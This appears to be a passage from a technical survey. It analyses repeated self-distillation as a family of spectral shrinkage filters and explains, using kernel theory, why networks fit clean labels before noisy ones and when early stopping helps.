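The shrinkage still increases from round to round, but it levels off. Setting g_new equal to g_old gives the limit

g = s/(s + λ/(1 − ξ)),

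which is a ridge filter with a larger penalty. At ξ = 0.5, for instance, endless distillation has the same effect as doubling λ. In the limit, the student is back on the ridge path and can't beat a well-tuned ridge fit. Choosing a different weight for each round avoids this, and *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) examines how much such extra rounds can gain.

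## Repeated self-distillation and the best possible shrinkage

Repeating self-distillation with the same mixing weight in every round ends in another ridge fit. If the weight changes from round to round, the filter can take many more shapes. Since each round turns the previous filter g_old into r·(1 − ξ + ξ·g_old), k rounds with the same penalty give a polynomial in r:

g = a₀·r + a₁·r² + … + aₖ·r^(k+1), with a₀ + a₁ + … + aₖ = 1.

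The coefficients add up to 1 because a direction with r = 1 is not shrunk in any round. Almost any coefficients that add up to 1 correspond to some choice of weights. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) derive this form in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*. They also show that letting each student learn from all the earlier models has no benefit over learning from only the latest one.

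### From ridge to gradient flow

Each round of pure distillation multiplies the filter by r, so more rounds shrink the coefficients more. More steps of gradient descent shrink them less. Distillation can also reduce shrinkage, but this takes negative weights. At ξ = −1, one round gives

g = 2r − r² = 1 − (1 − r)².

The student's labels are then 2y − ŷ, the original labels plus the teacher's residuals y − ŷ. Since ridge predictions are linear in the labels, the student equals the teacher plus a ridge fit to those residuals. *L₂ boosting in kernel regression* (2009) notes that Tukey proposed this correction in 1977 and called it "twicing". The residuals contain both noise and the signal that the teacher shrank away, so twicing lowers the bias and raises the variance.

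One can keep going, fitting whatever residuals remain and adding the result to the model. After k fits the filter is

g = 1 − (1 − r)^k.

This is iterated ridge regression, which Kim and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper by Riley. It has no effect on plain least squares, where r is already 1 in every direction with s > 0. *Recursive bias estimation for multivariate regression smoothers* (2011) makes the same point about every method that only projects the labels, because the first projection leaves nothing for a second one to fit.

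Fitting residuals looks like a different procedure from distillation, but it produces filters from the same family. Expanding 1 − (1 − r)^k gives a polynomial in r whose coefficients add up to 1. Matching them shows that k − 1 rounds of distillation reproduce k fits of iterated ridge if round j uses the weight

ξⱼ = −j/(k − j).

For three fits, the weights are −0.5 and −2, and the filter is 3r − 3r² + r³.

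Now let the penalty grow with the number of fits, so that λ = k/t for a fixed t. The share of each coefficient that remains unlearned is

(1 − r)^k = (1 + ts/k)^(−k),

which tends to exp(−ts) as k grows. That is the unlearned share under gradient flow stopped at time t. Ridge regression is therefore self-distillation with no rounds, and early stopping is a limit of self-distillation with negative weights.

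The convergence is slow in strong directions. With s = 1 and t = 10, ridge leaves 9% of the coefficient unlearned, two fits leave 2.8%, ten fits leave 0.1%, and gradient flow leaves 0.005%. Still, each additional fit recovers part of early stopping's advantage in these directions.

### An example with three directions

Suppose there are three directions with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and v = 0.01. Least squares has an error of v/s in each direction, for a total of 1.11. The table gives the lowest coefficient error each method can reach for two signals. In the first, all three squared coefficients are 1. In the second, the coefficient in the weakest direction is zero, so anything the model fits there is noise.

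| Method | Squared coefficients 1, 1, 1 | Squared coefficients 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Ridge | 0.601 (λ = 0.01) | 0.182 (λ = 0.036) |
| Twicing | 0.604 (λ = 0.025) | 0.156 (λ = 0.087) |
| Early stopping | 0.610 (t = 69) | 0.134 (t = 18) |
| One pure round | 0.601 (λ = 0.0042) | 0.152 (λ = 0.015) |
| Principal component regression | 1.11 | 0.110 |
| One round with λ = 0.002, ξ = 6 | 1.103 | 0.103 |
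| Lowest possible for any filter | 0.601 | 0.101 |

The last row comes from using the ideal filter b²/(b² + v/s) separately in each direction.

When the coefficients are equal, ridge with λ = 0.01 shrinks every direction by the ideal amount, so no other filter can beat it. A pure round of self-distillation from a well-chosen teacher comes very close. A pure round also reduces the error when the teacher's penalty is too small. At λ = 0.004, the teacher's error is 0.696 and its student's is 0.601.

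The order changes when the weakest direction contains only noise. These are the filters behind the errors in the right-hand column:

| Eigenvalue s | Ideal | Ridge | Early stopping | One pure round | λ = 0.002, ξ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

Ridge and early stopping can't remove the third direction without also losing much of the second, because their filter at s = 0.01 is always at least a tenth of their filter at s = 0.1. A pure round relaxes this limit to a hundredth. With a free mixing weight there is no such limit, because the one-round filter can be written as

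g = s·(s − (ξ − 1)λ)/(s + λ)²,

which is zero at s = (ξ − 1)λ. With λ = 0.002 and ξ = 6, that is exactly 0.01. (The filter would be negative for smaller eigenvalues, but this example has none.)

More rounds can close the remaining gap. With λ = 0.01 and weights of about −0.53, −2.11 and 8.98, three rounds produce the ideal filter. The teacher's error is 0.351, and the three students' errors are 0.502, 0.900 and 0.101. The first two students are worse than the teacher, so stopping whenever a round fails to help would miss the best result. Dang and colleagues show that choosing the best weight for each round in turn keeps the error from rising, but this may not produce the best final model.

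All of this depends on knowing that the third coefficient is zero. If it is 1, the student with ξ = 6 has an error of 1.103, almost as high as that of least squares.

### How much repeated rounds can gain

Pareek and colleagues work out how large the advantage can be for predictions at the training inputs. If m directions have positive eigenvalues, all distinct, then m rounds with a common penalty provide enough free weights to set the filter separately in each direction. Setting each filter to its ideal value gives an error of v times the sum of those values, and more rounds can't lower it.

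The gain is largest when the whole signal lies in one direction. The ideal filter keeps most of that direction and drops the others, so the error is at most v. Pareek and colleagues prove that tuned ridge has an error of at least 0.98·m·v if the signal is strong enough, namely if

‖β‖² > 99·m·(v/s_min)·(s_max/s_min),

where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest positive eigenvalues. With such a strong signal, a ridge penalty large enough to remove much of the noise would add even more bias. The best penalty is therefore tiny, and ridge includes the noise of all m directions almost in full. The error ratio is close to m, which can be as large as the number of inputs.

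The comparison with a single round is weaker and also requires the largest eigenvalue to be at most twice the smallest positive one. Under that condition, the proof shows only that one optimally tuned round has an error of at least about m·v/517, so it guarantees an advantage for repeated rounds only when there are more than 517 directions. The true difference could be larger than this bound implies.

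These gains require the signal to lie along a single eigen-direction, though not necessarily the strongest one. If the squared coefficients are all equal, or the positive eigenvalues are all equal, tuned ridge already has the lowest possible error, so repeated self-distillation cannot improve on it.

Distillation can treat two directions differently only if their eigenvalues differ, and small differences require large weights. In a simulation with four directions, the best weights grew as the eigenvalues moved closer together. The equations that determine the weights also become more sensitive to small errors, so the weights would be difficult to estimate accurately from noisy data.

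Pareek and colleagues tested one and two rounds of self-distillation on three datasets from the public UCI machine learning repository. The error is a quadratic function of the coefficients a₀, …, aₖ, so measuring it on held-out data for a few choices of weights is enough to find the best ones. One round needs three measurements for each penalty, at ξ = −1, 0 and 1.

On air-quality data, tuned ridge had a test error of 2.01. One round of self-distillation reduced it to 1.99, and two rounds reduced it to 1.06, 47% below ridge. Two rounds also did best at predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections, but distillation did not improve predictions of the energy use of household appliances.

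The air-quality result is not an example of stronger shrinkage. The chosen weights were −0.9 and −16.2, which give the filter

g = 17.2r − 30.8r² + 14.6r³.

This is above 1 for every r between about 0.07 and 1, and reaches 2.9. The student therefore enlarges most least-squares coefficients. For predictions at the training inputs, the ideal filter never exceeds 1, so the gain probably comes from something else, such as a difference between the training and test data.

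### One round for each unusually strong direction

For new inputs, the best filter is harder to find because the sample's eigen-directions differ from the population's. Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, find it for a spiked covariance model, in which the inputs have the same variance in all directions except a few, the spikes, where it is larger. The number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion, and each round may have its own penalty and weight.

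Without spikes, tuned ridge has the lowest limiting error of any continuous filter, and distillation can't improve on it. With J spikes of different strengths, reaching the lowest error takes J rounds of distillation with the right settings. Of the J + 1 penalties, counting the first teacher's, exactly J are negative.

The case of one spike shows where the extra round comes from. Let the variance be 1 + δ along the spike and 1 elsewhere, and let γ = p/n. Write C for the squared true coefficient along the spike and A for the squared length of the rest of β. The sample's eigen-directions mix the spike with the other directions, and those with larger eigenvalues contain more of it. In the limit, the average squared coefficient among sample directions with eigenvalue s is B(s)/p, where

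B(s) = A + C·γ(1 + δ)/[(1 + δ)(γ + δ) − δs].

For errors in the coefficients, the best filter follows the familiar rule for a single direction, with this average in place of b²:

g = s·B(s)/(s·B(s) + γσ²).

Take δ = 4, γ = 2, σ² = 1, A = 1 and C = 4. The formula then becomes

g = s(s − 17.5)/[(s + 0.91)(s − 16.41)].

One round of distillation from a teacher with penalty λ₀ to a student with penalty λ₁ has the filter

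g = s(s + (1 − ξ)λ₀)/[(s + λ₀)(s + λ₁)].

The two expressions match if λ₀ = −16.41, λ₁ = 0.91 and ξ = −0.07. Plain ridge has only one factor in its denominator, so no penalty makes it reproduce this filter.

In this example, the spike produces a sample eigenvalue of 7.5, and the other positive sample eigenvalues lie between 0.17 and 5.83. Ridge with λ = 0.91 would keep only 89% of the coefficient in the spike's direction. The student multiplies the ridge filter by (17.5 − s)/(16.41 − s), which rises from 1.07 at s = 0.17 to 1.12 at s = 7.5, where the student keeps the whole coefficient. The negative penalty is safe here because no sample eigenvalue is close to 16.41.

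Each additional spike adds a fraction to B(s) and therefore a factor to the denominator of g, which requires one more penalty and one more round. For predictions on new inputs, the best penalties are the same and only the weights change.

The theorem requires the signal to have a component along every spike and a component outside all of them, but the spikes don't have to be strong enough to stand out among the sample eigenvalues. Under these conditions, Lecoiu and colleagues prove that the best filter has strictly lower error than principal component regression, gradient descent with any finite number of steps, and any finite number of distillation rounds with a common penalty.

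The size of the improvement varies widely. The table gives the largest reduction in limiting excess risk, relative to tuned ridge, found by varying the strength of one spike.

| Spikes | Inputs per example p/n | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 2 | 7 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 12% |

The two cases with one spike differ only in p/n, so the much larger gain at p/n = 10 is due to that ratio. The two cases with two spikes also differ in the signal, the noise level and the strength of the other spike. The calculations use known parameters, and estimating the settings from data would reduce the gain. In a simulation with 700 examples and 1,400 inputs, again with the ideal settings, distillation had the lowest error at every spike strength. When the spike's extra variance exceeded about 9, tuned ridge did worse than principal component regression with a single component.

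Lecoiu and colleagues also tried one round of self-distillation with the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. The lasso is not a spectral filter, so the theorem does not cover it. In a simulation with 400 examples, 800 inputs and one spike, the best student still had lower error than its teacher at every penalty, and the best teacher for distillation was not the best lasso fit.

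### Other covariances

Few real datasets have exactly equal variances outside a handful of directions. Lecoiu and colleagues therefore prove a second result for general covariances, provided the population variances lie between two positive limits. Every round can then use the same penalty, fixed at any positive value. As the number of rounds grows, the best achievable error approaches the lowest error of any continuous filter.

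The proof uses the fact that, with a common penalty, the filter g equals r·P(r), where r = s/(s + λ) and P is a polynomial with P(1) = 1. Since the sample eigenvalues s are bounded above, r stays below a value less than 1. The condition P(1) = 1 therefore does not restrict the filter at any eigenvalue that occurs, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval that contains the values of r.

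Unlike the result for spikes, this theorem does not specify how many rounds a given problem needs. It also does not cover inputs whose variances fall towards zero, such as those for which early stopping has its largest advantage over ridge.

The weights can be chosen using the training data. For a fixed penalty, Lecoiu and colleagues estimate the prediction error by a form of generalised cross-validation and minimise it over the coefficients a₀, …, aₖ, which is a convex quadratic problem. They prove that the selected model is asymptotically at least as good as the best continuous filter if the number of rounds and the limit on the total size of the coefficients both grow like the logarithm of n. For a thousand examples, the natural logarithm is about 7, but the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it.

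Tuning a single round is difficult because leaving out an example changes the teacher as well as the student. Their estimate avoids this difficulty. A student's fit can be computed from the ridge fit by differentiating with respect to λ, and they apply the same differentiation to the corrected ridge errors. The estimate therefore includes the left-out example's influence on every model in the chain.

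### A more flexible filter without new information

The best filter for a spiked covariance is also a weighted sum of J + 1 ridge filters. In the example with one spike, the optimal weights are

1.063·(ridge fit with λ = 0.91) − 0.063·(ridge fit with λ = −16.41).

Both fits use the original labels, so one can compute them in parallel and combine them without a teacher or a student. Every model in a chain of distillation rounds likewise rescales the same least-squares coefficients, so distillation improves on ridge through a more flexible filter, not through new information. Lecoiu and colleagues leave open whether distillation has any advantage over fitting such a filter directly.

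*Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (Lu, Goodhill and Hu, 2026) fits the filter directly. The filter is s times a polynomial in s, with coefficients chosen to minimise the leave-one-out error. An exact formula gives the leave-one-out predictions from a single eigenvalue decomposition, so the method needs no repeated training. When the number of coefficients grows like the logarithm of n, the method's error approaches that of the best sufficiently smooth filter. Under suitable conditions, each unnecessary coefficient adds an error of only about 1/n.

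The filters they approximate can exceed 1 and can fall as s increases, which neither ridge with a positive penalty nor principal component regression allows. In simulations with 1,000 examples, a variant that treats the largest eigenvalues separately had at most about 1% more excess error than the best method in each setting. On single-cell sequencing data and recordings of neural activity, Lu and colleagues report better predictions than the competing filters gave on most tasks. In a linear model, a direct fit can therefore provide the flexibility of repeated distillation with less computation. Distillation only requires retraining the model, so it remains possible where an eigenvalue decomposition is impractical.

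The value of the extra flexibility also depends on what it is compared with. Kim and colleagues consider all filters that stay between 0 and 1 and never decrease as s increases. They prove that if the signal's variance is at most a fixed multiple of the noise variance, principal component regression with the best threshold has an error on new inputs at most a constant times that of any such filter. On some problems its error is smaller than that of ridge, early stopping and iterated ridge by a factor of order √n, because a sharp threshold removes all the variance from the weak directions.

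In the three-direction example, principal component regression has a lower error than ridge when the weakest direction is pure noise (0.110 against 0.182), but a higher error when all the coefficients are equal (1.11 against 0.601). The theorem allows the second outcome because it holds only up to constant factors. It also does not cover the optimal distilled filters, since negative penalties can push a filter above 1.

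## Why wide networks fit clean labels before noisy ones

When some training labels are wrong, a deep network often learns to predict the true classes first and fits the wrong labels only later. In the kernel regime, a network trains like a linear model on fixed features, so the filter for early stopping explains this order.

### Experiments with random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that standard networks can fit completely random labels. A network with 1.6 million weights fitted random labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, without any change to the training settings. Its accuracy on test images was 9.8%, no better than guessing, compared with 85.8% after training on the true labels. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the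 true ones. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

When they trained on the original labels, they found mixed evidence for early stopping. Without other regularisation, test accuracy on ImageNet peaked at 63.2% and fell to 59.8% by the end of training, but on CIFAR-10 they saw no potential gain from stopping early.

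Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied the order in which networks fit real and random labels by randomising between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, and fell as they fitted the noise. Meanwhile, the learned function became more complex, in that an imperceptible change to the pixels was enough to change the predicted class for a growing share of inputs.

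They also trained a network for a single epoch (one pass through the data) from 100 different random starts. With real labels, the network got some examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. With random labels, examples differed much less in how often the network got them right, which suggests that it fits each such label more or less separately.

### The kernel of a wide network

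Let θ be a network's weights and θ₀ their random starting values. In the kernel regime, the output for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where the fixed features φ(x) are the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. Their inner products form the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. The approximation improves with the width of the network, meaning the number of units per layer.

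Suppose the network's output is zero at the start, and let K be the matrix of kernel values between the n training examples. K/n has the same positive eigenvalues as X'X/n, where the rows of X are the examples' features. Each eigenvector of K/n is a pattern over the training set, with one number per example. By time t, gradient flow has fitted a share 1 − exp(−ts) of the labels' component along a pattern with eigenvalue s. How early the network fits a label therefore depends on the eigenvalues of the patterns that contribute to it.

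Suppose that 100 training examples form a cluster. The kernel is 1 between an example and itself, 0.9 between two different examples in the cluster, and 0 between these examples and all others. The true label is +1 throughout, but 20 examples carry the label −1. The average label is then 0.6, and we can split the labels into two parts:

- a shared part, which is 0.6 for every example
- an individual part, which is +0.4 for each correct label and −1.6 for each wrong one.

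The shared part is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1. The individual part sums to zero, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and its gap closes 901 times more slowly. The table shows the predictions during training. The new input has a kernel value of 0.95 with one mislabelled example and 0.9 with the rest.

| Training time t/n | Correctly labelled example | Mislabelled example | New input near a mislabelled one | Distance moved by the weights |
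|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.85 | −0.41 | 0.09 | 16 |
| ∞ | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 | 25 |

Until t/n = 4.7, the network assigns all 100 examples to the right class, including the 20 with wrong labels. It eventually fits the wrong labels and then also misclassifies the new input. A new input equally similar to all 100 examples would get a prediction of about 0.6 even at the end of training, so fitting the wrong labels mainly harms predictions for inputs close to a mislabelled example.

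The last column shows how far the weights are from their starting values. To fit a component of a given size along a pattern, the weights must move a distance inversely proportional to the square root of the pattern's eigenvalue, so they must move farther to fit patterns with smaller eigenvalues.

### A proof for clustered data

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove a similar result for a network of finite width with one hidden layer. They train only the hidden layer's weights, with squared loss, and make these assumptions about the data:

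- The inputs have length 1 and form K clusters of similar size, each within a small distance ε₀ of its centre.
- All examples in a cluster have the same true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes are at least δ apart.
- In each cluster, at most a share ρ of the labels is wrong. The errors need not be random.

If the clusters are tight enough, the hidden layer is wide enough and ρ ≤ δ/8, then after a certain number of steps the network very probably gives the right class for every input within ε₀ of a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples.

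The theorem limits ρ because wrong labels can shift a cluster's average label by up to 2ρ, and the average stays closest to the true label if the shift is below δ/2. This would allow ρ up to δ/4, but the theorem sets the limit at δ/8 to leave room for other errors. It therefore covers up to 25% wrong labels for two classes labelled −1 and +1, but less than 3% for ten evenly spaced classes, which is far below what networks withstand in practice. When Li and colleagues randomised half the labels in MNIST, a network whose training was stopped early predicted the true label for nearly all the training images.

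If the network easily separates the clusters, the required number of steps is at most of order K, regardless of the number of examples n. The number of steps times the step size gives a training time of about one over the smallest of the K strong eigenvalues. That is long enough to fit the shared label of every cluster but much too short to fit the weak patterns. The required width also depends on the number of clusters and not on n.

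By the stopping time, the weights have moved at most order √K, plus a small term that grows with ε₀. Fitting even one wrong label can require them to move much farther. If two inputs are ε₀ apart and their labels differ by δ, the output must have a slope of at least δ/ε₀ between them to fit both labels. For inputs 0.01 apart with labels −1 and +1, that slope is 200. A randomly initialised network is much flatter, and Li and colleagues prove that its weights must move at least order δ/ε₀ to make it steep enough.

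The kernels of photographs also seem to have few strong patterns, although photographs do not form such tidy clusters. Li and colleagues used a network with about 270,000 weights to compute the features φ(x) of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Only 10 to 20 singular values of the feature table exceeded a tenth of the largest. The kernel's eigenvalues are the squares of these singular values, so only 10 to 20 patterns had eigenvalues above a hundredth of the largest. The distribution of singular values was similar before and after training.

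### Penalising the distance from the start

If staying close to the starting weights protects against label noise, one can penalise the distance directly, as Li and colleagues suggest. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, analyse this method. In the notation used here, they minimise

(1/n)·Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)² + λ·‖θ − θ₀‖².

In the kernel regime, training with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their initial values θ₀ is ridge regression on the features φ(x), so training to convergence gives the filter s/(s + λ). Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead.

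Their second method gives each training example its own trainable number bᵢ, which starts at zero. Training fits f(xᵢ; θ) + √(nλ)·bᵢ to the label, and the bᵢ are dropped afterwards. Hu and colleagues prove that, in the linear approximation, the weights follow exactly the same path under both methods. The bᵢ work like the many weak random inputs that can replace an explicit ridge penalty.

For two classes whose labels flip with probability p < ½, they bound the error rate on clean data by roughly

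½·√λ·D + constant·√p/((1 − 2p)·√(nλ)),

where D is the distance the weights would have to move to fit the clean training labels. The remaining terms vanish as n grows if D grows more slowly than √n. A larger λ raises the first term, which comes from bias, and lowers the second, which comes from label noise. If D stays bounded, both terms go to zero when λ shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

In tests on two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, both methods performed about as well as early stopping, and the weights changed little. Hu and colleagues then trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows test accuracy for the second method at the last epoch and for early stopping at the epoch that did best on validation data.

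| Wrong labels | Early stopping | Extra number per example |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.7% | 92.1% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| 60% | 79.1% | 82.6% |

The kernel theory does not explain these gains of 1.5 to 3.5 points, because Hu and colleagues think ResNet-34 is probably outside the kernel regime.

### A distillation teacher that stops early

*Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) argues that a teacher's predictions are useful because its training stopped early. An overparameterised teacher trained to convergence reproduces its training labels, so its predictions give a student no information beyond those labels. If training stops at time t, the teacher's predictions contain most of the strong patterns and little of the weak ones.

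One experiment tested this argument on CIFAR-100 with a large teacher network and a five-layer student. Of teachers trained for 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 epochs, the 80-epoch teacher produced the best student, even though longer training did not reduce the teacher's own accuracy. This fits the argument, but it is one experiment with one pair of networks, and there are other explanations of why distillation helps deep networks.

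Dong and colleagues also propose a form of self-distillation that needs only one training run, in which the network's predictions gradually replace the original labels. At each step, the label for an example is

α·(original label) + (1 − α)·h(current prediction),

where α falls during training and h is a function that sharpens the prediction, for example by rounding it to the nearest class.

The method depends on h. Without it, the gap between the prediction and the new label would be α times the gap between the prediction and the original label. With squared loss or cross-entropy (the negative log of the probability that the model gives the label), this would only multiply each gradient step by α. The network would follow its usual path more slowly, and if the values of α had a finite sum, the result would be ordinary early stopping.

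Sharpening changes the training labels. In the cluster above, the early predictions are about 0.6, which h rounds up to 1. A mislabelled example then has the training label −α + (1 − α) = 1 − 2α, which becomes positive once α falls below one half. From then on, the network trains towards the right class on all 100 examples.

For two classes, squared loss and a very wide network with one hidden layer, Dong and colleagues prove that the outputs on the training examples converge to the true labels. They assume that the examples form tight clusters, with fewer than half the labels wrong in each. Training no longer needs a stopping time, but the timing of α matters. It has to stay close to 1 until the network has learned the clusters, and then fall slowly. The longer α takes to become small, the tighter the clusters must be, because the network has more time to fit the wrong labels.

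Dong and colleagues' method reached 90.8% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise after 600 epochs, while ordinary training overfitted. The best competing method in their comparison reached 87.6%, but that figure matches one Hu and colleagues list for ResNet-34. Dong and colleagues used a different network, which may explain part of the difference.

### Early-learning regularisation

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, also use a network's earlier predictions but leave the labels unchanged. They first prove that a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on two noisy clusters learns in the same order.

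In this classifier, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the gap between its predicted probability and its label. At first, all the gaps are about equally large, so the correctly labelled majority determines the gradient's direction. As the classifier improves, the gaps shrink for correctly labelled examples and grow for mislabelled ones. The mislabelled examples eventually dominate the gradient, and the classifier fits them.

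Early-learning regularisation counteracts both changes. For each example, let p be the vector of predicted class probabilities and q a running average of past predictions. The method adds a constant times the average of

log(1 − p·q)

to the cross-entropy loss. This term falls as the current prediction agrees more with the past ones.

Suppose an example of class 1 has the wrong label 2, with p = (0.6, 0.4) and q = (0.9, 0.1). The cross-entropy contributes 0.6 to the gradient for class 1, which lowers the score of the true class. The new term contributes −0.46 times its constant. If the constant is above about 1.3, the example therefore pushes the network towards the true class despite its label. For correctly labelled examples, the term keeps the gradient from fading once the network fits them.

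On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, the method raised the test accuracy of ResNet-34 from 81.9% to 89.2%. Early stopping alone may provide more than half of this gain, since Hu and colleagues reached 86.4% with it, using the same architecture and a similar noise level. Liu and colleagues also tested the method on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop images. Its labels were taken from the surrounding text, and about 38% of the labels are wrong. The method raised accuracy from 69.1% to 72.9%, or to 74.8% with a second network and other additions.

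### Which assumptions carry the argument

Small weight movement matters most because it keeps the features and eigenvalues fixed, so one filter describes all of training. Making the network very wide is one way to guarantee this. If the features change substantially, the strong patterns at the end of training may differ from those at the start, and the initial kernel no longer determines what the network fits first.

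Squared loss makes each pattern evolve separately, at a constant rate s. With cross-entropy, the rates change during training and depend on the other patterns. Liu and colleagues proved that a model can still fit clean labels first, but their theorem covers a linear classifier and gives no filter.

The argument also holds only if the errors are scattered. If annotators give the same wrong label to most of a cluster, that label becomes the pattern its examples share. The network then learns it as early as it would have learned the correct label, so stopping early can't remove the error.

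Even with scattered errors, the order in which a network fits labels does not determine whether stopping early improves predictions on new inputs. In experiments in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026), the predictions of larger and deeper convolutional networks barely deteriorated after the networks fit random labels.

### Fine-tuning language models

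Practitioners usually fine-tune a pretrained language model for only two to five epochs. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) explain this with the kernel account. They linearise the network around its pretrained weights instead of random ones, so the network only has to learn the difference between the pretrained function and the target function.

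The stopping rule of Raskutti and colleagues then applies to this difference. A smaller difference leaves less bias to remove, so the variance outweighs the bias sooner. A good pretrained model should therefore need little further training. In a network of finite width, the kernel also changes slightly at each step, and the resulting error builds up, which is another reason to stop early.

Sun and Raskutti prove that, at an ideal stopping time, the squared error falls at least as fast as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of fine-tuning examples. For kernel eigenvalues that fall like k^(−2ν), they expect the same faster rate as in kernel models, N^(−2ν/(2ν+1)). They also describe early stopping as approximately ridge regression around the pretrained weights. (They equate λ with the step size times the number of steps, but the matching penalty is about one over that product.)

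The proof needs a very wide network, squared loss and small weight movement. The movement must be small during pretraining too, so that the pretrained weights lie close to a random initialization. That is hard to reconcile with the features that language models learn during pretraining. The linear approximation might still hold during fine-tuning, but this theorem does not prove that it does.

Sun and Raskutti estimated ν for six language tasks from 100 examples each, using GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. The estimates were 0.60, 0.58 and 0.54 for the three regression tasks and 0.62, 0.55 and 0.51 for the three classification tasks. In both groups, fine-tuning gave better results on tasks with larger ν. On the task with ν = 0.62, judging whether product reviews were positive, the model came close to its best accuracy with fewer than 500 examples.

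This is weak evidence for the theory. Two rankings of three tasks would both be correct by chance one time in 36, and the tasks also differ in difficulty. The predicted effect is also small, since the rates alone imply that the errors for ν = 0.62 and ν = 0.51 differ by a factor of only about 1.35 at 500 examples. The experiment also didn't test the stopping rule itself, because Sun and Raskutti stopped training when the error on held-out data no longer improved.

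## When deep networks do not benefit from early stopping

Stopping training early helps only if the test error would otherwise rise. Networks fit clean labels before noisy ones, so the error should start rising when a network begins to fit the noise. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found this pattern in small and shallow image networks. In larger, deeper ones, the test error hardly rose, even after the network had fitted every random label.

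### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's training set contained 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats labelled +1, 2,800 dogs labelled −1, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled +1 or −1 at random. A network can learn a rule that separates cats from dogs, but it can only memorise the labels of the automobiles. During training, the researchers tracked the test error, which is the share of 2,000 new cats and dogs that the network misclassifies, and the memorisation error, which is the share of training automobiles whose labels it gets wrong.

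In their simplest model, only the output layer was trained, and the convolutional features kept their random starting values. They compared it with fully trained convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, and with two residual networks, which have shortcuts around some layers and nominal depths of 16 and 28. Each model came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trainable weights per training image. They trained with squared loss for 1,500 epochs, without weight decay, and averaged about 30 runs per curve.

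In the fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks, the test error fell and then rose as the memorisation error approached zero. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after memorising all 1,400 random labels, and it rose little afterwards. If anything, the comparison favours early stopping, because it uses the test images to pick the best epoch.

Memorisation here means only that the output has the same sign as the training label. Interpolation also requires the output to equal that label, +1 or −1, exactly. After 1,500 epochs the training loss was still positive and slowly falling, so the experiment doesn't rule out a later rise in test error.

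Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with many variations:

| What they changed | Settings | Result for large, deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Cross-entropy, random crops and flips, a falling learning rate, up to 2,000 epochs | Test error levelled off near its lowest value |
| Optimiser | Half the learning rate, larger batches, no momentum, or Adam | Smaller late rise than in smaller or shallower networks |
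| Training set size | 1,536 to 9,216 images | Test error stayed near its lowest value |
| Share of random labels | 0 to 80% | Test error stayed near its lowest value |
| Images with random labels | Cats and dogs instead of automobiles | Lowest test error after memorisation, but a visible rise in some networks |

The last variation, in which the random labels belonged to cats and dogs, is the hardest test. Automobiles look so different from cats and dogs that a network might memorise them without changing its predictions for those two classes. In this variation, the deeper networks of the two larger sizes still reached their lowest test error after memorisation. With squared loss, the test error of some of these networks then rose visibly, but with the cross-entropy recipe it stayed close to its lowest value.

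This variation used 20% random labels. With two classes, half of those are right by chance, so only about 10% of the labels were wrong. The runs with up to 80% random labels all used automobiles.

### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesize that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are noisy. Earlier experiments on all ten CIFAR-10 classes contradict this. In one, a 34-layer residual network trained with 40% noisy labels did several percentage points better when training stopped early.

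Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, found that whether early stopping helps also depends on the dataset. They called overfitting benign if validation performance did not drop while the network fitted more of the training data. By this definition, an 18-layer residual network overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, but a 50-layer network on ImageNet did not. They trained the ImageNet network for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, and the best model came from the middle of the run.

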